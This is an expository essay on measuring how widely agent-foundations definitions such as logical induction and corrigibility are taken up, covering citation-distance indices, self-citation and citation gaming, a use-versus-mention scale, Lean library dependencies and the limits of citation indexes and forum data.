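Wan and colleagues found that citations at infinite distance, which come from people unconnected to the cited scholar, tend to determine the *c*-index. When a scholar has more of these citations than the longest finite distance among their citations, the index equals the number of these citations. The longest finite distance in the computer science data was 25 links, while one scholar had 62,196 citations. The index equaled the number of citations from unconnected people for most of the scholars they examined with between 50 and 1,000 citations.

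They proposed the *x*-index to avoid this, and Li, Wan and Xiao (2025), in *Distinguishing True Influence from Hyperprolificity with Citation Distance*, give it the following form. It adds up a weight for every citation:

*w*(*d*) = 1 − e^(−*d*/*d̄*),

where *d* is the distance and *d̄* is the average finite citation distance in that year's data. A self-citation has weight 0 and a citation from someone with no connecting chain has weight 1. Each extra link adds less than the one before.

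Li and colleagues tested the *x*-index on 73 million citations in computer science. They compared 59 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, with 231 "hyperprolific" authors who had published more than 72 papers in a single year. The thousand researchers with the highest *h*-index, a standard measure combining paper and citation counts, included 142 of the hyperprolific authors and only 13 of the award winners. The *x*-index tended to rank the award winners higher, and the hyperprolific authors lower, than the *h*-index, total citations, number of papers and a network-based score did. This is good evidence that distance is somewhat informative about influence. But the test compared two extreme groups of people in a huge field, and an index could pass it without being accurate about any single idea.

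The 40 works show what happens on a small scale. Suppose the group of ten has written papers with the originators, the group of six has written only with the group of ten, and the four single authors have no co-authors. The distances are then 0, 1, 2 and infinity. With *α* = 1, the *c*-index of the definition is 4, which is just the number of unconnected authors. The *x*-index depends on the average distance, and so on which population one uses to calculate it:

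| Source of citing works | Distance | Weight if *d̄* = 3 | Weight if *d̄* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originators (20 works) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group of ten | 1 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Group of six | 2 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Four single authors | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 40 works | | 9.8 | 17.8 |

An average of 3 would be plausible for computer science as a whole, where 3 was the most common citation distance in 2018. The average within these 40 works is 0.61. The same definition scores almost twice as high when compared with its own literature. A small field spread across mathematics, philosophy, computer science and two web forums has no obvious wider population to use instead.

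The four single authors are a bigger problem. They contribute 4 of the 9.8 points because no co-authorship chain connects them to the originators. Yet all four might hold grants from the originators' funder, or have learned the definition in a discussion on the Alignment Forum. Someone who only publishes alone is at infinite co-authorship distance from everyone, including close colleagues. This matters more among independent researchers who develop ideas together and write them up separately than in a large laboratory science, where people who work together usually publish together.

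Links also expire, because both versions of the *x*-index use only papers from the current year and the four before it. Two people who wrote a paper together in 2016 and none since would have no direct link by 2021. If no other chain connected them, the index would give their citations of each other full weight. Schulz and colleagues kept every earlier co-authorship, which solves this problem but makes everyone appear more closely connected. In a field where people move between a few employers, the choice of time window could reverse a comparison between two definitions.

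Schulz and colleagues also object to discounting nearby citations at all, because good work can improve an author's position in the network, making it partly a result of quality. Suppose one of the four single authors likes the definition so much that she writes a paper with its originators. Her next solo paper that uses it then has a weight of 0.28 instead of 1 (again with *d̄* = 3), although her opinion of the definition has only improved. Using the ties she had when she first adopted the definition avoids this problem.

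Their solution, the *s*-index, compares each author's citations with those of the 1,000 authors whose positions in the network are most similar. One researcher in their data received only seven citations in 2016 but ranked at the 72nd percentile of the comparison group, because its members were also poorly placed in the network. This seems fairer than a fixed discount, but a field of a few dozen people does not have 1,000 comparable authors. They would have to come from fields with different publishing habits, which might account for much of the measured difference.

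### Flagging unusual rates

Instead of correcting every count, one can look for authors or groups whose rates are abnormal. Analysts at Clarivate, the company that owns the Web of Science citation database, published such a procedure in 2020. They had noticed that a few candidates for its annual list of highly cited researchers owed much of their success to citing themselves. They examined 3,517 researchers in 21 fields. Within each field they found the lower and upper quartiles, *Q*₁ and *Q*₃, which mark off the middle half of the self-citation rates, and drew a line at

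*Q*₃ + 1.5(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

If the quartiles in a field were 4% and 10%, the line would be at 10 + 1.5 × 6 = 19%. A higher line, with 3 in place of 1.5, picked out the most extreme cases. The analysts stressed that crossing either line is only a reason for an expert to look at the person's publications.

In most fields, the median self-citation rate was about 6% or less. The ordinary range ended at around 9% in chemistry but continued without a break to at least 30% in mathematics, and the analysts noted that mathematics may consist of many small, isolated fields. Agent foundations is small, fairly isolated and largely mathematical, so a self-citation rate that would look suspicious in chemistry may be normal there.

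The procedure needs enough researchers to show what is ordinary. If a field has eight established authors whose self-citation rates are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95%, the quartiles are 35% and 75%. That puts the cutoff for an unusual rate at 135%, which nobody could exceed because a self-citation rate can't be higher than 100%.

Individual rates also miss citation clubs, whose members trade citations with one another. Each member's self-citation rate can stay low while the group's citations of itself rise. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for such an effect across whole countries. They defined a country's inwardness as

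*I* = 100 × *S*/*C*,

where *C* is the number of citations the country's papers receive and *S* is the number of "country self-citations", in which the citing and cited papers have at least one country in common.

Italy became a natural test after a 2010 reform required scientists who wanted a university post or a promotion to pass thresholds based on their number of articles, their citations and their *h*-index. The rules counted self-citations. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% for papers published in 2000 to 30.73% for those published in 2016. Until 2008 it had grown about as fast as in comparable countries. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.29 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.98 across all eleven countries in the study and 5.47 in Germany, which had the next largest rise. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research areas. The acceleration began slightly before the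 new rules. Baccini and colleagues attribute this to citations made after 2011 to papers published a few years earlier.

They could not observe gaming directly, so they inferred it by ruling out other explanations. More international collaboration would raise inwardness, but Italy's collaboration had not grown unusually. Italian researchers might have moved to narrower topics of mostly national interest, but it would be strange for this to happen in so many fields at once, in one country, just as the rules changed. The inference is reasonable for the country as a whole, but it does not identify which citations or researchers were responsible.

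Baccini and Petrovich later extended the work to 50 countries and corrected a flaw in it. The earlier study had counted all citations up to 2016, so papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had one. Because self-citations tend to arrive sooner than other citations, this inflated the self-citation rates of recent papers. With a fixed two-year window, country self-citation rates fell in most countries between 1996 and 2019. Italy was still an exception, along with Colombia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Ukraine. Baccini and Petrovich attribute these exceptions to policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. Their argument is stronger if such policies were rare in the other 38 countries.

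The same flaw could easily mislead someone comparing an old definition with a new one. If a definition receives six self-citations and two citations from other researchers in its first two years, its self-citation rate is 75%. If it then receives four more self-citations and 18 more citations from others over the next eight years, its overall rate falls to 33%. A definition from 2024 will therefore look more dependent on its authors than one from 2014, even if outsiders are taking it up just as quickly.

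China's record shows why author-level and group-level rates need separate columns. Between 1996 and 2018, its country self-citation rate rose by 24.1 points, while the rate that counts only citations between papers sharing a Chinese author fell by 22 points. Chinese researchers were citing themselves less and others in China more.

Measuring the inwardness of a research community requires deciding who belongs to it. In the example of 40 works, inwardness is 50% if the group contains only the originators, 75% if it also includes their co-authors in the group of ten, and 90% if it includes the group of six as well. It might be 100% if the group includes everyone who posts on the same forum. Agent foundations has no boundary comparable to the national borders that define the group for Italy.

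Even if the boundary were clear, the small number of citing works would hide a change. With 40 independent citing works, half of them from insiders, the standard error of the insider share is √(0.5 × 0.5/40), or about 8 percentage points. For the difference between two periods with 40 works each, it is about 11 points. A rise as large as Italy's could therefore easily occur by chance, and connections among authors increase the uncertainty further. Baccini and colleagues could also compare Italy with ten other countries to estimate what would have happened without the reform, but agent foundations has no similar communities to compare it with.

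### Cumulative work and gaming

Most self-citation has an innocent explanation. Anyone who proves a further property of logical inductors has to cite the paper that defined them, even if she wrote it herself. Otherwise she would have to repeat the definition and the earlier proofs, and readers would not know where to check them. Close colleagues who divide a problem between them cite one another for much the same reason. Wallace and colleagues argue that even large groups whose members keep using one another's work need not be citation cartels, though they add that such fields may have trouble finding independent reviewers for papers and grants.

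Gaming is different because its purpose is to raise a score. Even in the Italian case, where the incentive was clear, its start date was known and other countries were available for comparison, the evidence was indirect. None of these studies examined agent foundations, so they provide no evidence that anyone in the field pads or trades citations. An incentive like Italy's would be a reason to look for gaming, but researchers whose jobs and grants do not depend on citation counts have little to gain from inflating them.

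A theorem that depends on a colleague's definition and a courtesy reference to the same colleague each add one citation, and every formula above gives them equal weight if they come from the same distance. Someone has to read the citing papers to tell them apart.

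## Telling use of a definition from mention of it

Someone has to read a citing work to tell whether it uses a definition or only mentions it. Readers will agree more often if they settle the tests beforehand. The scale below has five steps, and a work gets the highest step it reaches. The last column gives hypothetical examples of works that cite the definition of corrigibility.

| Step | Test | What authors citing corrigibility might do |
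|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed | The definition appears among others, and the reader learns nothing particular about it. | Name it in a sentence about open problems in AI safety |
| 2. Explained | The authors describe the definition or contrast it with something else, but their own argument is complete without that passage. | Describe it, then study a different property |
| 3. Adopted | The authors use the defined term as their own vocabulary, but an ordinary phrase would leave every conclusion the same. | Call their system "corrigible" where "easy to correct" would do |
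| 4. Used | A theorem, algorithm or experiment fails, or needs rebuilding, without the definition. | Prove that a certain design meets the definition |
| 5. Needed | The work passes the test for step 4, and people with no interest in the definition wanted the result. | Use the definition to prove that operators can always switch off a machine they already run |

Steps 1 and 2 count as mention, and steps 4 and 5 count as use. Adoption is uptake, but removing the definition would change only the later paper's wording. Each definition needs its own score. The paper on logical induction, for example, contains a criterion, an algorithm that meets it and many theorems, and a later author may need only one of them.

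Step 4 applies Frege's test to other people's work. Removing the word alone never breaks a proof, so the reader also has to imagine removing its content. Even then, the test is easy to pass on Boddy's reading, because anyone who defines a new kind of object can usually prove some small fact about it.

Step 5 excludes such theorems. A good way to apply it is to try stating the result without the defined term. For example, the groupoid version of van Kampen's theorem finds the loops in a circle, which topologists wanted to know whether or not they cared about groupoids. Topologists have other ways to find those loops, so "needed" means that the argument people actually rely on would fail without the definition.

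The scale suits logical inductors, reflective oracles and FairBot better than corrigibility and mesa-optimizers. If researchers sort trained models by whether they are mesa-optimizers and then compare the two groups, their experiment depends on the definition, and the paper reaches step 4. If they only use the term to pose a question more clearly, the paper stays at step 3, even if that question is the most valuable thing in it. It would therefore be unfair to use scores alone to compare a definition that came with theorems to one that did not.

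### How often citations reflect use

In at least one field, most citations don't involve using the cited work. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) took 465 citations from a collection of 20,527 papers on computational linguistics. An expert labelled each one as related work, comparison, use of the cited work or extension of it. Only 14.6% were uses or extensions. At that rate, about six of the 40 works in the earlier example would use the definition. None of the four labels covers whether anybody wanted the result, so the labels can't be used to estimate how many of the six would reach step 5.

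A second expert labelled some of the same citations. The two agreed on 83.6% of them when using four labels, and on 93.9% when choosing only between important (use or extension) and incidental. Important citations are rare, so much of the second figure could be due to chance. Two people who each labelled 14.6% of citations important at random would agree 75% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.76 if the shared citations had the same mix as the rest. This is good agreement, and it suggests that experts in a field can tell use from mention fairly reliably.

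Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a program to find important citations. When they set it to find 90% of the important ones, 65% of the citations it picked were correct. In a set of 1,000 citations, 146 of them important, it would pick about 202, of which about 71 would not be important.

The program used shared authorship as a clue, since people often extend their own work. This is sensible in a search engine, but it ruins a comparison of insiders with outsiders, because the originators would be credited with more use partly for being the originators. Another clue, the similarity of the abstracts, had a precision of 14% on its own, which is no better than picking at random. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière infer that self-citations are more relevant than other citations from the greater similarity of the abstracts. The low precision weakens that inference, as two papers can share a topic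 without either depending on the other.

Other classifications sort citations by purpose. Jurgens and co-authors (2018) released ACL-ARC, a dataset of about 2,000 citations labeled with six functions: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues prompted twelve open language models to assign these functions. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65 out of 100 on ACL-ARC and about 78 on SciCite, a larger dataset with only three classes. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) breaks a similar decision into a series of conditions, one of which separates methods that authors build on from methods they use directly.

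Newer models also make many mistakes. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared two of them with the majority verdict of three people on 90 citing sentences. Gemini-3-Flash matched the majority on 73% of the sentences (kappa 0.60) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60% (kappa 0.39). If Gemini's error rate were the same on the 40 works, about 11 labels would be wrong, more than the six uses expected among them. A literature this small doesn't need a classifier, since a person can read 40 papers. It would help to have two readers and to hide the authors' names from them, so that neither judges insiders more generously.

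The readers should also look beyond the citing sentence. *Citing Less Critically* had GPT-5.1 write its own version of each citation. According to Gemini's labels, the share that contrasted the cited work with something else fell from 35% to 19%, and the share that cited it in support rose from 34% to 56%. As more authors draft papers with language models, the tone of a citation will probably become a worse guide to what they thought of the work. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) gave GPT-5 the full text of both papers and asked it to compare how the citing authors frame the earlier work with how that work was originally presented. Frege's test requires at least this much context, because a reader has to follow the whole proof to know whether it would survive.

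Citing sentences also omit a lot of influence. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) asked authors which earlier works had most directly inspired their paper's central hypothesis or method. Citing text was available for 1,640 of the named works, and a classifier found a passage that described building on the work for only 124 of them (7.6%). Two people then checked 40 of the remaining works and found no such passage in the available text for any of them, so classifier errors explain little of the low rate.

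Only about 18% of the authors they approached replied, and 4% of the papers with a known field came from computer science and mathematics. A definition can also inspire a paper without being used in it, or be used without having inspired the work. Use should be easier to judge in mathematical papers than in most others, because careful proofs include the definitions they depend on by name.

### Counting use in proof libraries

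Some mathematicians write their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. The software also records which earlier definitions and theorems each proof relies on, so people can count direct use without reading any prose. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted this record from Mathlib, the largest mathematical library for Lean. The record contained 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items) and 8.4 million links, each from a declaration to one it depends on.

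This comes close to automating Frege's test. If someone deletes a definition, Lean rejects every proof that relied on it. The record even helps with step 5, since in 43.9% of the links a theorem's proof relies on an item that its statement does not name. Lean can't check whether anyone wanted the theorem.

The raw counts are a poor guide to fruitfulness:

| Declaration | What it is | Declarations that depend on it directly |
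|---|---|---|
| OfNat.ofNat | Lets Lean read a numeral such as "2" as the right kind of number | 89,936 |
| Eq.refl | The fact that everything equals itself | 69,580 |
| CategoryTheory.Category | The definition of a category, a system of objects and arrows between them | 44,487 |
| Real | The real numbers | 26,637 |
| TopologicalSpace | The definition of a topological space | 25,310 |

The top two items rank so high because Lean automatically inserts 74.2% of all links while filling in details that a mathematician would leave out. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic result, is not among the 100 most used declarations.

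Removing the automatic links would leave other errors. A definition that comes early gets a high count because everything built on it needs it. A definition can also rank high because of an arbitrary choice. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms get ever closer together, and one piece of that construction ranks near the top of the library on a measure of how well an item connects others. If Mathlib had used Dedekind cuts, another standard construction, different items would have received those links, and mathematicians would know the same facts about real numbers.

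Finally, a theorem raises a definition's count even if nothing else depends on that theorem, as is the case for 44.8% of theorems in Mathlib. Some of these are copies that a tool makes by translating theorems about multiplication into theorems about addition, and each copy adds to the counts of the definitions it contains. A person could also inflate a count by splitting one proof into ten small lemmas. Weighting each link by the importance of the item it comes from would help, but the ranking would then depend on how importance is measured. Li and colleagues tried three measures, and no declaration made the top ten on all of them.

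They also tried removing items from the network, which is quite different from Frege's test despite sounding like it. Removing Eq.refl disconnected only 6 of 308,054 items, and they concluded that declarations are individually expendable. But a network can stay connected while the proofs in it fail, and 69,580 declarations depend directly on Eq.refl.

The most informative links to a small group's definition come from other people's libraries. *TheoremGraph* (2026) covers 25 Lean libraries with 388,105 declarations, 90.5% of them in Mathlib, but its count of 9.6 million links includes only those within a library. When a group writes a library around its own definition, the links inside that library are much like self-citations. The same caution would apply to the Lean formalisation of cooperation between programs like FairBot.

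### Use without citation

Citation counts can also miss real use. Once a definition becomes common knowledge, authors stop citing its source, a pattern Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". The Nash equilibrium, a central concept of game theory, is a well-documented case. Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines it as a collection of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. John Nash introduced it in a 1950 paper as an "equilibrium point", and other people named it after him.

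McCain (2011), in *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, collected almost 5,300 database records from 1950 to 2008 for publications that cited one of two papers by Nash, used the phrase "Nash equilibrium", or did both. In the last decade of that period, between 60% and 70% of each year's publications used the phrase without citing either paper. A count of citations to those papers would therefore have found only 30% to 40% of the publications. The records also omit publications that used the concept without citing either paper or putting the phrase in a title or abstract. Some publications that included the phrase may have adopted only the vocabulary, so these figures measure uptake and not use.

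The share of uncredited uses also depends on whether one checks database records or reads the passages themselves. McCain (2012), in *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, repeated the exercise for "evolutionarily stable strategies", John Maynard Smith's term for strategies that, once common in a population, rare alternatives cannot displace. Among the 1,040 articles she found with the phrase, the share that cited none of his main publications, according to database records, peaked at 62% in 2002. The share of uncredited uses was lower when she read the passages, because she then counted a citation of anyone's work beside the phrase as credit. Citations of other people's work acknowledge a source but do not add to the originator's citation count.

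Authors sometimes fail to cite work that influenced them. Pandey and colleagues found that, among papers with complete reference lists, 89 of the 839 works that authors named as inspirations (10.6%) were missing from the list.

Uncited use is easiest to find when the term is distinctive. A search for "mesa-optimizer" will return few irrelevant results, but a search for "corrigible" will return many, because it is an older English word meaning "correctable". Searching by content avoids that problem but can return papers that are similar without drawing on the definition. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) looks for papers that follow up earlier authors' suggestions, both among the citing papers and by searching for similar content. Retrieving more candidates mainly added papers on neighbouring topics and rarely changed the conclusion about whether anyone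 had taken up a suggestion. A content search for a definition may also find people who invented the same idea independently, which is not uptake.

Obliteration is unlikely to leave much outside use of definitions from agent foundations uncited. Members of a field stop citing a definition's source only after the definition becomes familiar, and few outsiders have heard of these. Inside a small group, everyone may know a definition so well that nobody cites it. Counting uncited use would therefore probably raise the figure for insiders much more than the figure for outsiders.

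### An example: heuristic estimators and logical induction

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments it receives. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, the algorithm should treat each as 4.5 on average and estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate should equal the exact sum, 78.

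Their main idea is that such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors. One way they formalise this is the property

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′), whenever Π contains every argument in Π′.

*G*(*Y* | Π) is the estimate of *Y* given the set of arguments Π. In the example, an estimator that hasn't yet been given the proof about √101 should expect its estimate to be 90 after it gets the proof. If it expected 91, it should already have raised its estimate.

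Christiano and colleagues discuss logical induction as related work. They explain that, as new proofs arrive, a logical inductor gives more weight to the prediction algorithms that have done well. They call the work similar to their own, but note that a logical inductor reasons inductively from track records, while they want an algorithm that reasons deductively from the arguments it is given.

The paragraph goes beyond a listing because it explains what a logical inductor is and how it differs from a heuristic estimator. But without it, the property above and the digit example would still stand, as would the two case studies, on products of correlated random variables and on the permanent of a matrix (a quantity similar to the determinant). Christiano and colleagues also do not call their own algorithm a logical inductor, so the citation belongs at step 2. Logical induction may still have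 influenced their thinking, but they trace the idea of unpredictable errors to Bayesian probability, where a reasoner who could foresee a change of mind would already have made it.

Other definitions in the same paper reach step 4. The new properties are properties of heuristic estimators, which Christiano and co-authors introduced in 2022. The paper also adapts "multiaccuracy", a term from research on algorithmic fairness for predictors that appear unbiased under a given set of statistical tests, and proves a proposition about it. The self-citation therefore reflects use, while the citation of logical induction, a definition by entirely different authors, is only a mention.

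Judging by their employers, the authors seem to be outsiders to logical induction. Four of the five did the work at the Alignment Research Center and Andrea Lincoln was at Boston University, while the logical induction paper came from MIRI. But one of them, Paul Christiano, wrote a 2015 paper on reflective oracles with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, and Taylor also co-wrote the logical induction paper. The collaboration distance is therefore 1, so this is an insider citation. The *x*-index would miss that link because the 2015 paper is too old for its time window.

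The citation is almost no evidence that logical inductors are fruitful. If anything, it is a rare published case of people who knew a definition and worked with something else. That counts only slightly against logical inductors, because Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm for a different purpose.

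## What the publication and forum records contain

Measuring the uptake of a definition requires a list of the works that adopted it. Nobody keeps such a list for agent foundations, so researchers have to compile one from catalogues of AI safety research, citation indexes and forum posts. Each of these sources leaves out something important.

### A database from 2020

In December 2020, the physicist Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations by their research. The database is now nearly six years old, so it is useful mainly as a record of the years when most of the definitions considered here were new.

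Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of traditionally formatted items, such as papers, books and preprints, that 17 safety-focused organisations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, had produced from 2016 to 2020. The database held about 360 of these. It also held about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from other organisations. Riedel and Deibel left these out of most of their analysis because its coverage of them was patchy.

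The database uses citation counts that an automated tool collected from Google Scholar. It assigns a paper to an organisation if an author worked there or if the authors thanked it for funding. If a paper belongs to several organisations, the database divides the citations equally, so two organisations sharing a paper with 60 citations get 30 each. The database is therefore one of the few sources that record ties other than co-authorship.

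Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that this is a poor measure of its importance. The database is even less suited to measuring uptake, because it has only a total citation count for each item, not who cited it or when. Nobody can use it to calculate a self-citation rate, a collaboration distance or an effective number of groups. It also puts agent foundations in the same category as all other technical safety research.

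Even simple trends depend on what one includes. Riedel and Deibel's counts of technical safety research for 2019 and 2020 were:

| Items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers together with blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

They could not explain the fall in the first row, and they called their selection of blog posts haphazard, so the rise in the last row may not be real either. But if researchers were moving from papers to posts, counting only papers would make the field seem to shrink even as it grew.

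Publication dates cause a similar problem. The database dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares, had been available since at least 2017 but counted as a 2020 paper. Three years of citations would therefore appear to have accumulated in a few months.

### Who the selection leaves out

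The database excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without concerns about transformative AI. This rule is reasonable for donors who want to support safety research, but it removes the best evidence of outside uptake. If a logician with no interest in AI safety proved a theorem with reflective oracles, her paper would not qualify. Her citation could still raise the cited paper's total, but the database would not distinguish it from a citation by a MIRI employee.

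The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that selecting papers by organisation skewed the list. He compared two 2019 papers with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included the one with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted the other, which had four times as many citations and would easily have topped that year's list. Riedel agreed that the list favoured safety organisations and that this was unfair to unaffiliated researchers, whom he had no easy way to track. He added the missing paper but expected to remove it later, because he thought people would have written it without any interest in transformative AI.

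Steinhardt also asked what would happen to work on verification, which tries to prove that a neural network will behave within stated limits. He thought that if a small group at MIRI had written papers on this subject, they would have qualified even if academics had ignored them. Yet two early papers by academics, which many others were building on, seemed likely to be excluded. Riedel replied that he would rather exclude the hypothetical MIRI papers too, since as a layman he could not judge which academic papers were notable. This would treat both groups alike, but it would not help anyone measuring uptake. When outsiders adopt an idea for their own purposes, their papers stop looking like safety research, so a catalogue of safety research becomes less complete as the idea spreads.

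MIRI's publication policy caused a different kind of gap, because by 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI work from 2020 in the database was papers that had first appeared as preprints years earlier. MIRI's own publication list includes a new preprint from that year, *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, but it came out in December, the same month Riedel and Deibel released the database.

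Such a policy can make a definition look more independent of its authors than it is. Suppose that insiders write 20 works a year with a definition and outsiders write five. Insiders then account for 80% of the total. If they publish only five of their 20, their share of the visible works falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind about the definition. The policy also makes it harder to see when insiders abandon a definition. A researcher who stops publishing on logical inductors may have given them up or may still be using them in private, and the public record looks the same in both cases.

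### One paper in several indexes

General citation indexes don't select papers by motive or employer, so they should be better at finding outsiders, but they have trouble with work that appears in several forms. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues defined logical inductors in *Logical Induction* (2016), which they released as a preprint and as a report in an online archive for computational complexity. MIRI's website has both a full version and an abridged one. In 2017, they published a 15-page conference proceedings paper on the subject under another title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. It has its own DOI, the permanent identifier that many indexes use to tell papers apart.

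The main paper's title and date vary between records. Andrew Critch, a co-author, lists it as "Logical Inductors" in his *Selected papers*, while an online bibliography lists it as Garrabrant (2020), *Logical induction*. Some forum writers have called the method "Garrabrant induction", which a search for the usual name would miss.

An index can treat the long paper and the proceedings paper as one work or as two. Suppose 30 works cite the long paper and 12 cite the proceedings paper, with five works citing both. Someone who looks up only the long paper will find 30 citations, and someone who adds the two totals will get 42, which counts five works twice. The number of works that cite at least one of the papers is 37.

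Paper and citation counts for individual authors also differ between indexes. SciSpace, an online index, lists 34 papers by Critch with 291 citations. Another index, Rankless, lists 11 papers with 58 citations on its page *Andrew Critch*. The totals may date from different years, but a difference this large probably has more to do with coverage. At SciSpace's average of 8.6 citations per paper, 11 papers would have about 94 citations, so the smaller number of papers could account for most of the gap. The rest could come from a narrower range of citing works or a different mix of papers. Rankless lists five of Critch's co-authors, none of whom worked on *Logical Induction*, which suggests that the paper may be missing from its list.

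SciSpace's profile of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, lists five papers with 21 citations in total. If *Logical Induction* is one of the five, SciSpace has found at most 21 citations of it. If it isn't, SciSpace has failed to credit a co-author. Either way, a person's total in such an index is a poor guide to how many people have used one definition.

A split author profile also distorts measures of independence. SciSpace has one profile for Benja Fallenstein, with nine papers and 93 citations, and another for Benya Fallenstein, with four papers and 56 citations. These are almost certainly the same researcher. Any program that relies on the profiles will treat citations from one profile's papers to the other's as independent, and may miss co-authorship links that run through the second profile.

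Attribution of papers to organisations is also unreliable. SciSpace lists seven MIRI papers for 2016, five for 2017, one for 2018 and none for 2019. MIRI's own list has two for 2018 and three for 2019, including *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which introduced mesa-optimizers. MIRI may well have published less in those years, but SciSpace's counts overstate the decline.

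The safest procedure for a small literature is to collect the citing works from several indexes, merge the duplicates by hand and check who wrote each one. This might take a few days for one definition with a hundred citations, though it would be impractical for a whole science. Even for a single definition, it would miss most of the forum discussion.

### Links, tags and votes

The people who built the Alignment Forum considered it a faster alternative to a journal or conference. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports other reasons for avoiding academic venues, which the AI professor David Krueger collected in 2023 from safety researchers outside academia. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody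 wanted to write them.

Indexes find citations mainly by matching the reference lists of papers to known works. A forum post usually links to papers in its text instead of listing references, and it seldom has a DOI. An index may therefore miss both the post and its links to papers, even if the post contains a complete proof.

One could count links instead, but a link doesn't show why the writer included it, so someone would have to read the post to place it on the five-step scale. Tags are even less informative. Forum users attach them to sort posts by topic, so a post that proves a theorem about logical inductors can have the same tag as one that complains about them. Users also write the tag descriptions. The one for logical induction is by abramdemski, Pace and others, and abramdemski is Abram Demski, who has written papers with Scott Garrabrant. The description explains the idea well,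 but it is hardly evidence that strangers have taken up the idea.

An upvote shows that a reader liked a post or wanted others to see it. The reader may have liked the writing or the author, or may agree with a conclusion that doesn't depend on the definition. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with high scores, so a total of 50 does not mean that 50 people approved. Votes are also anonymous, so readers can't tell how many research groups the voters came from.

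Forum data can also make one enthusiast look like a crowd. Writers often publish a long argument as a sequence of posts. If one author writes ten posts about a definition, each linking to all the earlier ones, the sequence contains 45 links between its own posts. If three other people write one post each, a count will show 13 posts about the definition, but the effective number of authors is

1 / [(10/13)² + 3 × (1/13)²] = 169/103, or about 1.6.

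Copies of posts inflate the count further. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, and GreaterWrong, a separate site, shows LessWrong's posts at different addresses. A program that collects pages from all three sites could count the same link three times.

Even a perfect count of forum links would be a poor measure of outside uptake, because taking part in the forum is part of what makes someone an insider. This is especially true of the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, a job in AI alignment is not enough to join, and new members need to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Posts there are therefore better evidence of what an established group finds interesting than of what other researchers find useful.

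Blogs elsewhere can provide better evidence. In 2016 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the new paper on logical induction in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, and wrote that it directly addressed a question his readers had repeatedly raised. A mathematics blog also explained the paper, and compared its problem with the informal way number theorists already assign probabilities to unproved statements. These posts mention the paper rather than use it, and a citation index would probably contain neither, but they show that the paper reached people well outside MIRI.

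### A theorem that few people discussed

Forum attention can also be too low. One academic complained that the forums had ignored his theorem about a hypothetical AI agent with a human mentor. He said it proves that if a certain parameter is high enough, the agent will not aim to kill everyone and will still be at least as intelligent as a human. A leading conference on the theory of machine learning had published his paper on it. His Alignment Forum post about the theorem received 22 upvotes and one comment, and as far as he knew, no AI safety syllabus included the paper.

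A reader who had put another of the author's papers on a syllabus replied that the result was weaker than this description suggested. The theorem applies only if someone can build an agent that reasons in the required way and whose initial set of hypotheses includes the truth. The reader also thought that the whole system would be safe only if the mentor knew what was safe. The author answered that the set of hypotheses could be as large as one liked, and that the theorem assumed nothing about the mentor, who could be a two-year-old. He accepted that parts of the design made the agent impractical to run, but complained that nobody seemed to be investigating whether such problems could be overcome, although computer scientists routinely make impractical algorithms more practical.

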